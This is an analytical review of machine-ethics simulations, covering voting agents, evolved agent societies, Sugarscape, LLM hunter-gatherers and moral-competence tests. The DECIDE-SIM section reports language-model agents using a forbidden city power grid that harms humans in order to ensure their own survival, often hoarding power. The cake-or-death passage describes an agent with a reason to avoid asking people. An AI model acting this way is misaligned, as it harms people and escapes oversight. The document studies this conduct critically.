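The act utilitarians probably benefited from overestimating how many votes they needed. In the larger run, they kept their intentions if they expected between 38 and 44 votes. Only 33 were needed, so even 38 was a comfortable victory. Had they known the true number, the same margin would have led them to keep their intentions at anything from 30 to 36 votes, and with 30 they would have lost. The finding that a margin of 3.5 is sufficient may therefore depend on the overestimate. Running the program again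 with the agents' assumed majority matching the real one would settle the question.

The scores also help to explain another result that surprised Wiegel. Rule utilitarians always received equal scores, whereas act utilitarians' scores varied a good deal. In the larger run, at least one agent stayed at home for all six votes and at least one voted every time. If each agent had a one-in-four chance of staying at home at each vote, regardless of its earlier choices, the chance that any of the 48 would stay at home all six times would be only about 1%. More likely, the program kept the agents' initial inclinations from one vote to the next. Under Rule 3, an agent that starts out inclined to stay at home can keep doing so as long as it believes its side is winning, while others vote.

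### Would an act utilitarian really stay at home?

In Wiegel's formula, an act utilitarian maximises its own utility, given what the others do, whereas Harsanyi's act utilitarian maximises everybody's utility. The difference is large when a single vote can affect many people.

In the vote with 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents, under the experiment's payoffs, a selfish supporter gains 40 from winning and gives up 10 by voting, so voting is worthwhile only if the chance of casting the decisive vote is above one in four. An act utilitarian counts a gain of 40 for each of the 1,000 supporters and a loss of 40 for each of the 800 opponents, a net gain of 8,000. Voting is then worthwhile if the chance is above 10 in 8,000, or one in 800. An act utilitarian can therefore have reason to vote even when a decisive vote is unlikely, because the net gain from winning is so large.

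The 2014 blog post *Consequentialism and voting* makes the same criticism of another of Harsanyi's examples, in which a measure passes only if all 1,000 voters turn out to support it. Harsanyi says that act utilitarians will vote only if they are reasonably sure that all the others will. But if each person loses 1 unit of utility by voting and the measure is worth 2,000 in total, a one-in-2,000 chance that everyone else will vote is enough to justify voting.

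Chances of this size are realistic in a close election. In *Utilitarianism and Voting* (2024), the philosopher Zach Barnett considers an election with 1,001 voters in which the weaker candidate has at least a 15% chance of winning, but less than a 1% chance of winning by 20 percentage points or more. That leaves a probability of at least 14% for the 101 results in which this candidate gets between 500 and 600 of the 1,000 votes besides one's own. If results become less likely the further they are from the forecast, a tie is the most likely of the 101, with a probability of at least 0.14 / 101, or about one in 720.

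As an electorate grows, a tie becomes less likely, but the result affects more people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, find that these effects roughly cancel, so for people who care about others, the expected value of voting hardly depends on the size of the electorate.

Harsanyi still has a point about coordination. If every act utilitarian is certain that nobody else will vote, each is right to stay at home, and the measure fails. With 800 opponents, the only other outcome that no act utilitarian could improve by changing their own choice is that exactly 801 supporters vote. This is better than the rule utilitarians' result, because 199 people are free to do something else. But act utilitarianism doesn't determine which 199, so the supporters need either luck or some way to agree on who votes.

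### Is "keep a winning intention" still act utilitarian?

Rule 3 is a way of agreeing, so agents who follow it may not be act utilitarians. With 36 votes against 32, no single vote is decisive. Any one of the 36 could have gained 10 by staying at home, without making anyone worse off, so an act utilitarian who knew the numbers would have stayed at home.

Wiegel gives two replies to a version of this objection. First, his agents do not know the numbers, and supporters may fall ill or miss their trains, so it can be rational to allow for error. Second, he argues that the strategy does well over a series of votes, especially for agents who care more about staying ahead of others than about getting the highest possible score.

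The reply about uncertainty is reasonable but limited, because an uncertain act utilitarian would multiply the chance of being decisive by what is at stake, and Rule 3 takes neither into account. Under Rule 3, an agent that expects a hopeless defeat should vote, even though one more vote would be as useless there as in a landslide victory. This makes sense only if the other supporters respond in the same way.

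Wiegel's reply about a series of votes unintentionally relies on rule-utilitarian reasoning, because it justifies an agent's choice by the results of a policy that all the agents follow. The concern with keeping ahead of others is not utilitarian at all, because utilitarians care about total utility. The experiment is therefore better understood as a comparison of two rules, "always vote" and "ask around, then vote if your side seems to need it".

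### A better rule for rule utilitarians

If the contest is between rules, there is no obvious reason to restrict rule utilitarians to the first. Harsanyi says they will all vote "if mixed strategies are not permitted". In a mixed strategy, each supporter leaves the choice to chance, for example by rolling a die and staying at home on a six.

Such a rule would have beaten the act utilitarians in the larger run. If 48 rule utilitarians faced 32 opponents and each voted with a probability of 85%, about 41 would vote on average, and they would lose about one vote in 800. Their mean score over six votes would be about 249, compared with the act utilitarians' 243, and they would not need to ask anyone for information. A rule under which exactly 33 of them voted would do better still, with a mean of about 259, or 247 if gathering information lowered their score by as much as it lowered the act utilitarians'.

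Wiegel accepts that mixed strategies might change the result and says he left them out to limit the experiment's scope. He adds that as rules gain more conditions, the two theories become harder to tell apart. This is fair, but it weakens his result, since the act utilitarians came out ahead only because the rule utilitarians had to use an unnecessarily wasteful rule.

Later models of voting drop the restriction. In *The Calculus of Ethical Voting* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2005), voting is a greater burden for some people than for others, and the best rule for each side sends only those with a low burden to the polls. Feddersen and Sandroni also criticise Harsanyi for not explaining why, in an example he published in 1977, a fixed share of the population votes for the candidate who is worse for society. If everyone agreed about which candidate was better, a single vote could be enough to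 elect the better one. In their model, people disagree about which candidate is better, and each side follows the rule that works best given what the other side does.

Coate and Conlin (2004), in *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, tested a model of this type on Texas referenda on alcohol sales. The model's predictions about when turnout would rise or fall broadly matched the data. This is evidence that people vote somewhat as rule utilitarians would, but not that rule utilitarianism is the better moral theory.

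### Do the two theories differ only over the cost of information?

Wiegel's main conclusion from the last step is that act and rule utilitarianism are two ends of one scale, at least where information is concerned. Act utilitarianism suits situations where information costs little, and rule utilitarianism suits those where it costs a lot. In a conference paper on the same experiments, in *Experimental Computational Philosophy*, Wiegel and van den Berg (2007) also treat the cost of information as the key to how well each theory works.

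This result follows from a short formula. Let q be the share of act utilitarians who stay at home in a winning vote, and c the points deducted per vote for information. An act utilitarian then scores 40 + 10q − c on average, while a rule utilitarian in the majority scores 40, so act utilitarians do better if 10q is greater than c. In the larger run, q was 0.25 and c was 2, so they scored 0.5 more per vote, or 3 more over six votes. In the smaller run, q was about 0.12, and they scored about 5 less over six votes.

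The cost of information matters here because Wiegel imposed it only on act utilitarians and let only them stay at home. The runs show how many agents stay at home under each decision rule and whether their side still wins, which the formula cannot show. But they do not show that information is the main difference between the theories, because a rule utilitarian could also follow a rule such as "find out how the vote stands if the cost of asking is low".

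Wiegel's agents vote in sufficient numbers because they learn about each other, but *Altruism and Voting* (Evren, 2012) suggests that information may instead reduce turnout. In its model, some voters are altruists who weigh the burden of voting against the expected benefit to everyone. If nobody knows what share of each side's supporters are altruists, the chance of casting the decisive vote falls only in proportion to the size of the electorate, and many altruists vote. If everyone knows the shares, they can usually tell who will win, and turnout in a large election is close to zero.

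Evren also offers some support for the idea that the theories overlap. His altruists weigh each vote separately, while Feddersen and Sandroni's rule-followers follow the best rule for their side. If people on the same side are sufficiently alike, both kinds of voter turn out in much the same way in large elections.

Wiegel then describes a paradox. Rule utilitarians may create the conditions in which act utilitarians prosper, because rules and institutions make people's behavior easier to predict, which lowers the cost of information. This is an interesting hypothesis, but the program can't test it, because the experimenter sets the cost by hand and the program has no institutions that could affect it.

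Harsanyi would reject the conclusion for a different reason. His earlier paper, *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), used voting to show that the two theories differ in practice, contrary to philosophers who thought them equivalent. But he thinks rule utilitarianism is more beneficial for taking account of how moral rules affect people's expectations and incentives than for improving coordination.

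His example is promise-keeping. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it would produce even slightly more utility than keeping it. Suppose a neighbour offers to repair someone's roof in June in return for help with the harvest in September. If the neighbour knows that the roof's owner is an act utilitarian, who will break the promise if a better use for those September days turns up, the neighbour may not repair the roof. Making information easier to get does not solve this problem, because the neighbour's accurate knowledge of the owner's morality prevents the exchange.

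The voting game does not test this argument, because none of its agents makes or relies on a promise. Testing it would require agents that know what kind of utilitarian they are dealing with and decide whether to be the first to help.

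## Simulating societies of moral agents

The neighbour in Harsanyi's example knows that the roof's owner is an act utilitarian. Peter Danielson had already built agents with this kind of knowledge. The programs in his book *Artificial Morality* (1992) play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and each can find out the other's strategy before choosing its own move.

One of the main choices in designing a simulated society is what the agents know about each other. The designer also has to decide whether the agents' morals are fixed or can evolve, whether they all have the same morals, and what counts as success.

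### Agents that can inspect each other

In a repeated game, a selfish player may cooperate only because a betrayed partner would retaliate. Danielson did not count this as morality, so his agents meet only once and have no future gains to protect. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, reports that Danielson wrote them in Prolog, a logic programming language. In their game, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

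The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a strategy for such encounters, the conditional cooperator, which cooperates only with players that will cooperate with it. This is harder to program than it sounds. The agent could run a copy of its opponent's program to predict what the opponent will do. But if the opponent is also a conditional cooperator, the copy has to run a copy of the first agent, which has to run another copy of the opponent, and so on, so neither agent ever makes a move. A programmer could stop this regress by having the agent cooperate with any program whose text is identical to its own, but the agent would then defect against a program that implemented the same strategy in different code.

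Danielson thought Gauthier's conditional cooperator was also too generous, since a rational agent has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate regardless. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with agents whose own cooperation depends on it, and exploits the rest. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains.

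If all the agents read each other correctly, the payoffs give these scores:

| Strategy | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Against defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

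The reciprocal cooperator wins only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Without that opponent, it ties with the conditional cooperator at 5 points.

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that conditional cooperators indirectly help defectors, because they support the unconditional cooperators whom defectors exploit. For example, in a large population where more than half cooperate unconditionally and the rest conditionally, a lone defector averages more than 2 points per game, while everyone else gets 2. But a reciprocal cooperator scores at least as well as a defector against every opponent, so defectors have no advantage over it.

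Philipps finds this reply disturbing. It resembles the reasoning of a farmer who kills all the rabbits to starve the foxes. Applied to people, it would mean getting rid of the careless so that profiteers have nobody to cheat. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. The contest can show which strategy spreads, but Gauthier and Danielson disagree about whether that makes the strategy moral, and more runs would not settle their disagreement.

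The ranking of strategies also depends on the game. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both do worst if neither swerves. Philipps notes that a "bully", which swerves for tough opponents and drives straight at soft ones, does well in this game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same policy would be irrational because it means cooperating with defectors.

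### Letting a moral sense evolve

Danielson wrote his agents' strategies himself, but in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) let theirs evolve to find out when natural selection would produce agents that help each other. Two hundred agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where food keeps appearing at random. Each agent loses 10 units of health per round, can see three cells in each direction and lives for at most 100 rounds. It has five to seven rules, such as "if the closest agent is younger than 10 and my health is below 20, steal". A rule can make it wander, forage, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or share a quarter of its own health.

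Agents that are old and healthy enough can mate. Their child inherits a random mix of both parents' rules, with a 2% chance of a mutation. Nobody rewards good behaviour, so a rule spreads only if the agents that have it leave more descendants. Spronck and Berendsen ran each society for 20,000 rounds and counted the actions of adult agents in the last 5,000.

They tried four basic designs, some of them in several versions. These are the average percentages of actions, with wandering left out:

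| Agents | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Family, with a built-in parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Family, without the instinct or stealing | 82.1 | – | 15.5 |
| Memory of who shared and who stole | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Reputation that can change | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Reputation, friendly for life after one gift | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| Reputation, hostile for life after one theft | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

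The minimal agents steal almost as often as they forage, and their societies are stable. Theft only moves health from one agent to another, and the victim cannot remember the thief. An agent that shares gets nothing in return.

In the family design, newborn agents are too weak to survive without help, and all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Spronck and Berendsen then added an instinct that makes parents feed their children when none of their rules applies. The societies survived, but the agents did not evolve rules for sharing, because the instinct made them unnecessary. Finally, the researchers removed the instinct and the possibility of stealing, and started with 900 agents. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and in those, parents did share with their children. The figure of 15.5% comes from this surviving 1%, and societies whose parents did not share would almost certainly have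 died out. Altruism can therefore evolve in this world, but it very rarely does.

Memory made little difference to sharing, probably because the agents moved around and died before they met the same neighbours often enough. Reputation, which everyone could see, had more effect when it was permanent. When a hostile reputation lasted for life, agents evolved rules for stealing from known thieves, so thieves robbed each other and often died before they could mate. Stealing fell to less than half its original level.

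Lifelong friendly reputations led to a little sharing, but the amount varied widely between societies. An agent earns this reputation with one gift and cannot lose it by stealing later, which may explain why stealing remained common. Spronck and Berendsen say that every design significantly reduced stealing, but in this one the drop from 45.9% to 37.8% is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

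They conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve even in a simple society under the right circumstances. This is true of their model, but their classification is generous because it counts foraging as "social investment", so an agent that only feeds itself gets a good moral rating.

### One moral theory for everyone, or a mixture

Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, gave each agent a fixed moral theory and compared the resulting societies. They used Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents gather sugar and spice from a grid and need both to live. The agents can also trade, lend, have children, catch diseases and kill members of other tribes. Each society starts with 250 agents and runs for 5,000 steps, and each agent lives for at most 100 steps. The researchers ran every theory from the same 500 starting positions, so any difference between runs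 with the same start comes from the theory.

Each agent gives every available action a score and takes the one with the highest. With *s* for the agent's selfishness, the formula is:

score = *s* × the agent's own happiness + (1 − *s*) × the total happiness of the others affected

An egoist has an *s* of 1, an altruist 0 and a utilitarian 0.5. The program estimates happiness mainly from gains in sugar and spice. Following Jeremy Bentham's account of pleasure, it also factors in how certain the gains are, how soon they will come and how long they will last. Future gains count half as much as present ones.

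Utilitarian societies almost always survived, and their average population was more than three times that of the others. More than half of the egoist and altruist societies died out. Egoists killed each other for their resources. Altruists gave no weight to their own lives, so they would starve or walk into an attack to spare others a slight inconvenience.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues then varied *s* in steps of 0.01. Even a trace of self-interest was enough for altruistic societies to survive, while selfish societies became unstable above about 0.8. At 0.8, an agent counts its own happiness only four times as much as each neighbour's, so five neighbours with as much at stake can still outweigh it. At 0.9, it takes ten such neighbours, and at 0.99 it takes a hundred. An agent rarely affects that many others at once, which probably explains why selfishness causes collapse only near the top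 of the scale.

The researchers also mixed egoists with utilitarians. When at least 40% of the initial agents were utilitarians, more than half of the societies ended up larger than they began. At 60%, three-quarters did, and the results varied much less from run to run. These results indicate how many utilitarians a society needs at the outset, but not whether the utilitarians then prospered or the egoists lived off them, which is what Danielson wanted to know about his strategies.

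The utilitarians here did not need discussion groups, unlike the act utilitarians in Wiegel's voting experiment, because taking a neighbour's last sugar affects that neighbour immediately and the formula includes the loss.

### Which moral type survives?

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, followed the fortunes of different moral types within one society. Their agents are hunter-gatherers run by a language model, GPT-5-mini. They can gather plants, hunt alone or together, talk, give food away, rob, fight and have children. All of them want to survive and reproduce, but they care about different people:

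- Universal agents care about everyone.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- Kin-focused agents care about their relatives.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves.

Each society starts with two agents of each type, and children always inherit their parents' type. The instructions therefore determine how each agent should behave, and the experiment tests which types last. Unlike agents in a simple payoff table, agents that use a language model can remember past encounters, negotiate and misjudge each other.

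Zhou and colleagues ran 20 societies in four settings. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

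In the baseline, food was plentiful and agents could see each other's moral type. Kin-focused agents did best because they accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own families. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents did best by sharing with each other and excluding free-riders. When moral types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one. Universal agents did not have to make this judgement, and they survived in all four runs.

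Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal morality has the advantage when others are hard to judge. The runs with hidden types support this, but the researchers also cite the runs with less time to talk, in which reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones. The number of runs is also small, and a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive four in a row one time in sixteen.

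They also say that selfishness did badly in every setting. Selfish agents did survive least often overall, but in the baseline they survived as often as reciprocal agents, and in two other settings they outlasted the kin-focused ones. Selfish agents also start at a disadvantage, because newborns usually need food from their parents and selfish agents, by definition, don't feed their young. Spronck and Berendsen's family societies died out because of a similar problem.

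The baseline result does not seem to depend on a particular language model. Kin-focused agents were the most successful type in six of eight runs with GPT-5-mini, seven of eight with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. The agents also generally behaved as instructed, since another model, GPT-5, identified their moral type from their actions 89% of the time. However, the researchers' conclusion about judging others depends on the other settings, which they ran only with GPT-5-mini.

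### What counts as success?

Kremer-Herman and colleagues count a society as better off if its population has grown. The utilitarians do much better by this standard, and they also live longer. But the average utilitarian is poorer than the average surviving egoist or altruist. The researchers point out that these averages leave out everyone who died in the other societies' early "murderous period", when starvation makes killing attractive. This is a good reason to distrust average wealth, but it does not show that a large population is better than a smaller, richer one. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and measuring success by population growth assumes that it is.

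Population growth can also hide how a society treats individuals. A utilitarian society may let a member die if this benefits the neighbours enough, however strongly the victim objects. Kremer-Herman and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsettling and a well-known criticism of utilitarianism, but the society still succeeds by their measures.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) presents DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which agents can survive by harming people outside their society. Four copies of the same language model have to stay alive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. According to their instructions, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it is forbidden and "directly harms humans". The instructions also give survival as each agent's "primary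 goal".

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs in each setting. The table gives the average number of times the four agents together used the grid, and the share of agents still alive at the end when power was scarce:

| Model | Uses of the grid, ample power | Uses of the grid, scarce power | Survival, scarce power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
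| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

Most of this harm was unnecessary. The researchers calculated that an agent needs 12.5 units of power to survive. When power is ample, it starts with 30 and never has to use the grid. When power is scarce, it starts with 10, so using the grid once is enough, and four uses would save the whole group. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36 uses. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini agent called its 16 units "dangerously low", although they were enough to last until the end. Some of the models were evidently hoarding power or misjudging their needs, so the results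 do not measure only how they weigh their own survival against human welfare.

Mohammadi and Yavari's figures show that nearly all agents using the most exploitative models survived, although the researchers write that these models failed to survive. The most law-abiding agents died more often, but they could all have lived too, because the battery held 10 units when power was scarce, exactly enough to give each agent the 2.5 it lacked. Judging by the researchers' index of the total power each group acquired, the Claude agents took nearly all of it. Fewer than two of the four survived on average, so they must have divided the power unequally, and none of them gave any to another. Mohammadi and Yavari cite an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which language-model agents also often overused a shared resource.

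In a further experiment, the program sent agents that had used the grid a message describing guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake", and sent agents that cooperated a message about satisfaction. When power was scarce, these messages reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 36 to 8.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 6.9. Some agents apologised or offered power to others. Mohammadi and Yavari say that the agents discovered these ways of making amends without being told to, but the wording of the guilt message comes close to an instruction to make amends.

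They also report that the messages work better than describing the same feelings in the initial instructions. This was true only of Qwen when power was scarce, where the instructions alone reduced its grid use to just 20.8. The two methods worked about equally well for Gemini when power was scarce, and both models used the grid less with the instructions alone when power was ample.

All 11 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the table is a poor guide to how current models would behave. It also doesn't suggest that more capable models behave better. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model used the grid 12 times as often as its 7-billion-parameter one when power was scarce. The smaller model may have been worse at using the grid, which required an agent to move to the right place first, so low rates of harm among weak models may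 reflect incompetence as well as restraint.

### Moral answers in groups

A group of agents may answer moral questions differently than its members would alone, even when the agents only discuss the questions. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MAEBE* with six models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. These models are now old, like those in DECIDE-SIM. The models rated 90 moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about causing harm for a greater good, such as inflicting extreme pain in an experiment that is certain to produce a valuable painkiller. Others were about caring equally for everyone, for example by sharing scarce food with a stranger.

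Each model first answered alone, 12 times per statement. The researchers then formed groups of six, either copies of one model or one copy of each model. The agents took turns in a shared chat for four rounds. In a third arrangement, they could communicate only through a supervisor, which summarised the others' answers and encouraged agreement. Agents answering alone received the same basic instructions as those in groups, so the main change was the discussion.

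For most models, the answers agents gave alone did not reliably predict the group's answer. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the agents were reinforcing each other's views. The average of the six models' separate answers did not reliably predict the mixed group's answer either.

Erisken and colleagues had a language model classify the one-sentence reasons that agents gave for their answers. It attributed 62.8% of Claude's relevant responses in the shared chats to peer pressure, compared with 42.7% for Llama, 24.8% for GPT, 10.1% for Qwen, 4.3% for DeepSeek and 0.2% for Gemini. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how readily a group agrees.

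The experiment encourages agreement, however. The researchers invite agents to change their answers if another agent has a stronger reason, and they chose the wording of the instructions so that most discussions would end in a single answer. The differences between models are more informative than the overall amount of conformity, though they also depend on how the classifying model distinguishes giving in from being persuaded.

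When the researchers told the supervisor to talk agents out of their first answers, the share of responses attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. The researchers suggest that a misleading supervisor makes agents rely more on their peers. But in this setup, the agents knew their peers' views only from the supervisor's summaries, so the peers' influence is hard to separate from the supervisor's.

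The models' individual answers were not very stable. The researchers reversed each statement, for instance by asking whether it is right to let millions suffer rather than cause the pain, and reversed the scale to match. A consistent model would choose the same number as before, but most models gave very different answers about causing harm, and some switched sides. Groups were similarly sensitive to the wording, so discussion did not fix this.

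### Which results recur?

Agents that help everyone while ignoring their own interests do badly in several simulations. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators exploit them, as do the selfish learners that Tennant and colleagues trained with rewards, and Sugarscape's altruists die even when there are no egoists. The universal hunter-gatherers help everyone and do well, but their goals include their own survival. This makes them more like Sugarscape's utilitarians, which count their own welfare along with that of others and also do well.

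In several experiments, what agents knew about each other also affected who prospered, though more knowledge did not always favour the more generous. Permanent bad reputations reduced stealing in Spronck and Berendsen's model, whereas Zhou and colleagues' universal agents got their best results when moral types were hidden.

The results on selfishness conflict. Selfishness ruins societies in Sugarscape, and selfish agents are the least successful type among the hunter-gatherers, but Spronck and Berendsen's thieves form stable societies, and the heaviest users of the grid in DECIDE-SIM nearly all survive. Much seems to depend on who is harmed. Sugarscape's egoists kill members of their own society. In Spronck and Berendsen's evolutionary model, theft only transfers health. The people who lose their electricity in DECIDE-SIM are not part of the simulation, so they cannot retaliate and their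 deaths would not lower the survival rate.

Other findings each come from a single set-up. They include the 40% threshold for utilitarians, the success of universal agents when moral types are hidden, the effect of messages about guilt, and the different rates of peer pressure. The threshold may be specific to Sugarscape's rules for food, combat and disease. The effect of guilt messages is even less certain, because Mohammadi and Yavari tested them on only two models, both chosen because they had behaved especially badly.

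## Testing whether an agent reasons morally

Some of the agents in DECIDE-SIM may have done little harm only because they were not very capable. To find out whether an agent reasons morally, a researcher can test whether it behaves acceptably, correctly judges what ought to happen, or reaches that judgement for the right reasons.

Suppose a robot nurse has learned to favour the patient in bed 1, because staff in the ward where it trained always put the sickest patient there. It now has one dose of a painkiller left. Ana, in bed 1, is in severe pain, and Ben, in bed 2, has a mild headache. The robot gives Ana the dose and, when asked who ought to get it, answers "Ana". Its behaviour is acceptable and its answer is correct, but Ana's pain plays no part in its decision. If the two patients swapped beds, Ben would get the dose.

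An agent can also behave acceptably without judging anything, as Moor's cash machine does, or judge correctly and then do something else.

### Dilemmas with the answer built in

Researchers usually show that a moral machine works by giving it a dilemma and checking that it responds as expected. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found that the trolley problem was the most popular, and lists three others:

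- In the burning room, a robot has to decide whether to risk its own destruction to save an object that a person values.
- In "cake or death", a robot has to choose between baking a cake and killing someone.
- In the lying dilemma, a health-care robot discovers that lies and guilt would get its patient to exercise.

The programmer often supplies the answer along with the dilemma. If the robot in the burning room is given the values the person places on the object and on the robot, it only has to compare two numbers. Nallur also describes a robot by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: do not harm people, obey orders and protect yourself, in that order. Every few seconds, the robot predicts the results of its next action and subtracts points for any violation, with the largest penalty for harm to people. If it protects somebody by disobeying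 an order, the experiment confirms that the penalties work as intended. That tests the code rather than the robot's moral reasoning, because the programmer made the moral decision when setting the penalties. The test is still useful, since Nallur warns that a single typing error could reverse the robot's priorities.

In MoralityGym, a benchmark by Rosen and colleagues, the designer chooses and ranks the norms. A high score therefore shows that an agent has learned the designer's ranking, and someone with a different ranking could consider the same agent a failure.

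Cake or death is more informative because it can expose a fault that nobody intended. Suppose a robot that is learning its values from people thinks they are equally likely to want cakes or deaths, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. It gets 1 point for each cake if people want cakes, or 1 for each death if they want deaths. The expected value of baking is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and that of killing is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the robot kills. It could ask somebody first, but if it predicts that the answer will be "cake", it expects 1 point if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it has a reason not to ask. Nallur describes the general problem as an agent manipulating its own values to avoid hard choices.

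Nallur accepts that the usual dilemmas cover few situations and may reflect the biases of the technologists who choose them. He expects researchers to keep using them anyway, because engineers need some objective benchmark and nobody has proposed a better one. More dilemmas would cover more situations but would not show why an agent gives the expected answer.

### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version in which the conversation is about morality. This version is attractive because the judges don't have to agree on a moral theory. But a conversation favours agents that are good at giving reasons over agents that act well, and judges could recognise a machine because it is more moral than a person.

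Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also described a comparative version. Judges read pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, without knowing which is which. They say which agent acted less morally, and the machine passes if they do not pick it more often than the human.

The two versions of the test can produce opposite results. In an experiment based on the idea, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's as better in almost every respect, including virtue and trustworthiness, so it passed by the comparative standard. When asked to identify the author, however, the participants guessed correctly more often than chance would predict, so GPT-4 failed to pass as human.

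Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that any such test rewards imitation. A machine can pass by deceiving the judges or by repeating poor arguments that sound human, and one that could do better than people doesn't have to do so to pass. The robot nurse would also pass the comparative version as long as the sickest patient was always in bed 1, because the judges would read only that it gave the dose to the person in severe pain.

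In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) add that the test measures conversation, while morality is mainly about what agents do. This is a fair criticism of the GPT-4 experiment, which compared written opinions. It applies less to the comparative version as Allen, Varner and Zinser described it, because that version can use real actions.

Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends passing the test as a sufficient but not necessary condition for acting morally, so a machine that fails may still act morally. This accounts for a machine that fails because it is recognisably better than a person, but it doesn't resolve the case of the robot nurse, where the problem is that the machine passes.

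### What a formal proof can establish

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification, by which they mean designing an agent whose reasoning people can inspect and use to predict what it will do. The strictest form is a mathematical proof. In model checking, for example, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether a stated property always holds.

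Nallur describes how Louise Dennis and colleagues used this method in 2016 on the software of an unmanned aircraft. The designers ranked a set of ethical concerns, and the checker confirmed that the aircraft would choose a plan that violated none of them or, if every plan violated at least one, the least unethical plan. Verifying four properties took four days. Nallur points out that the method relies on the designers having foreseen the aircraft's situation, and that checkers are too slow to produce a new proof whenever the situation changes in flight.

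A proof of this kind shows that the program follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right. If the designers had put damage to a runway above injury to people, the proof would have been just as valid. Similarly, a programmer who told the robot nurse to favour bed 1 could prove that it always does.

Proofs can still reveal more about an agent's reasons than dilemmas do. A researcher could have the checker look for any case in which swapping the patients' beds changes who gets the dose. If it found none, the result would hold for every combination of patients in the model, whereas an ordinary test covers only the combinations tried. This is practical for a small written program, such as a set of plans in JACK. A large language model contains no separate rule about beds or pain to check, so the evidence has to come from its answers and actions.

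### Changing one detail at a time

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them because of morally relevant considerations. The robot nurse performs well in its first ward but is not competent, which will matter when it moves to a ward with a different layout. For the same reason, Haas and colleagues consider competence critical for predicting what a model will do in future.

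They recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, with confirmatory ones, which look for positive evidence of competence. For the robot nurse, a researcher could change the beds, which should make no difference, and the patients' pain, which should:

| Situation | A robot that responds to pain | A robot that responds to beds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is in bed 1, in severe pain | Ana gets the dose | Ana gets the dose |
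| The patients swap beds | Ana gets the dose | Ben gets the dose |
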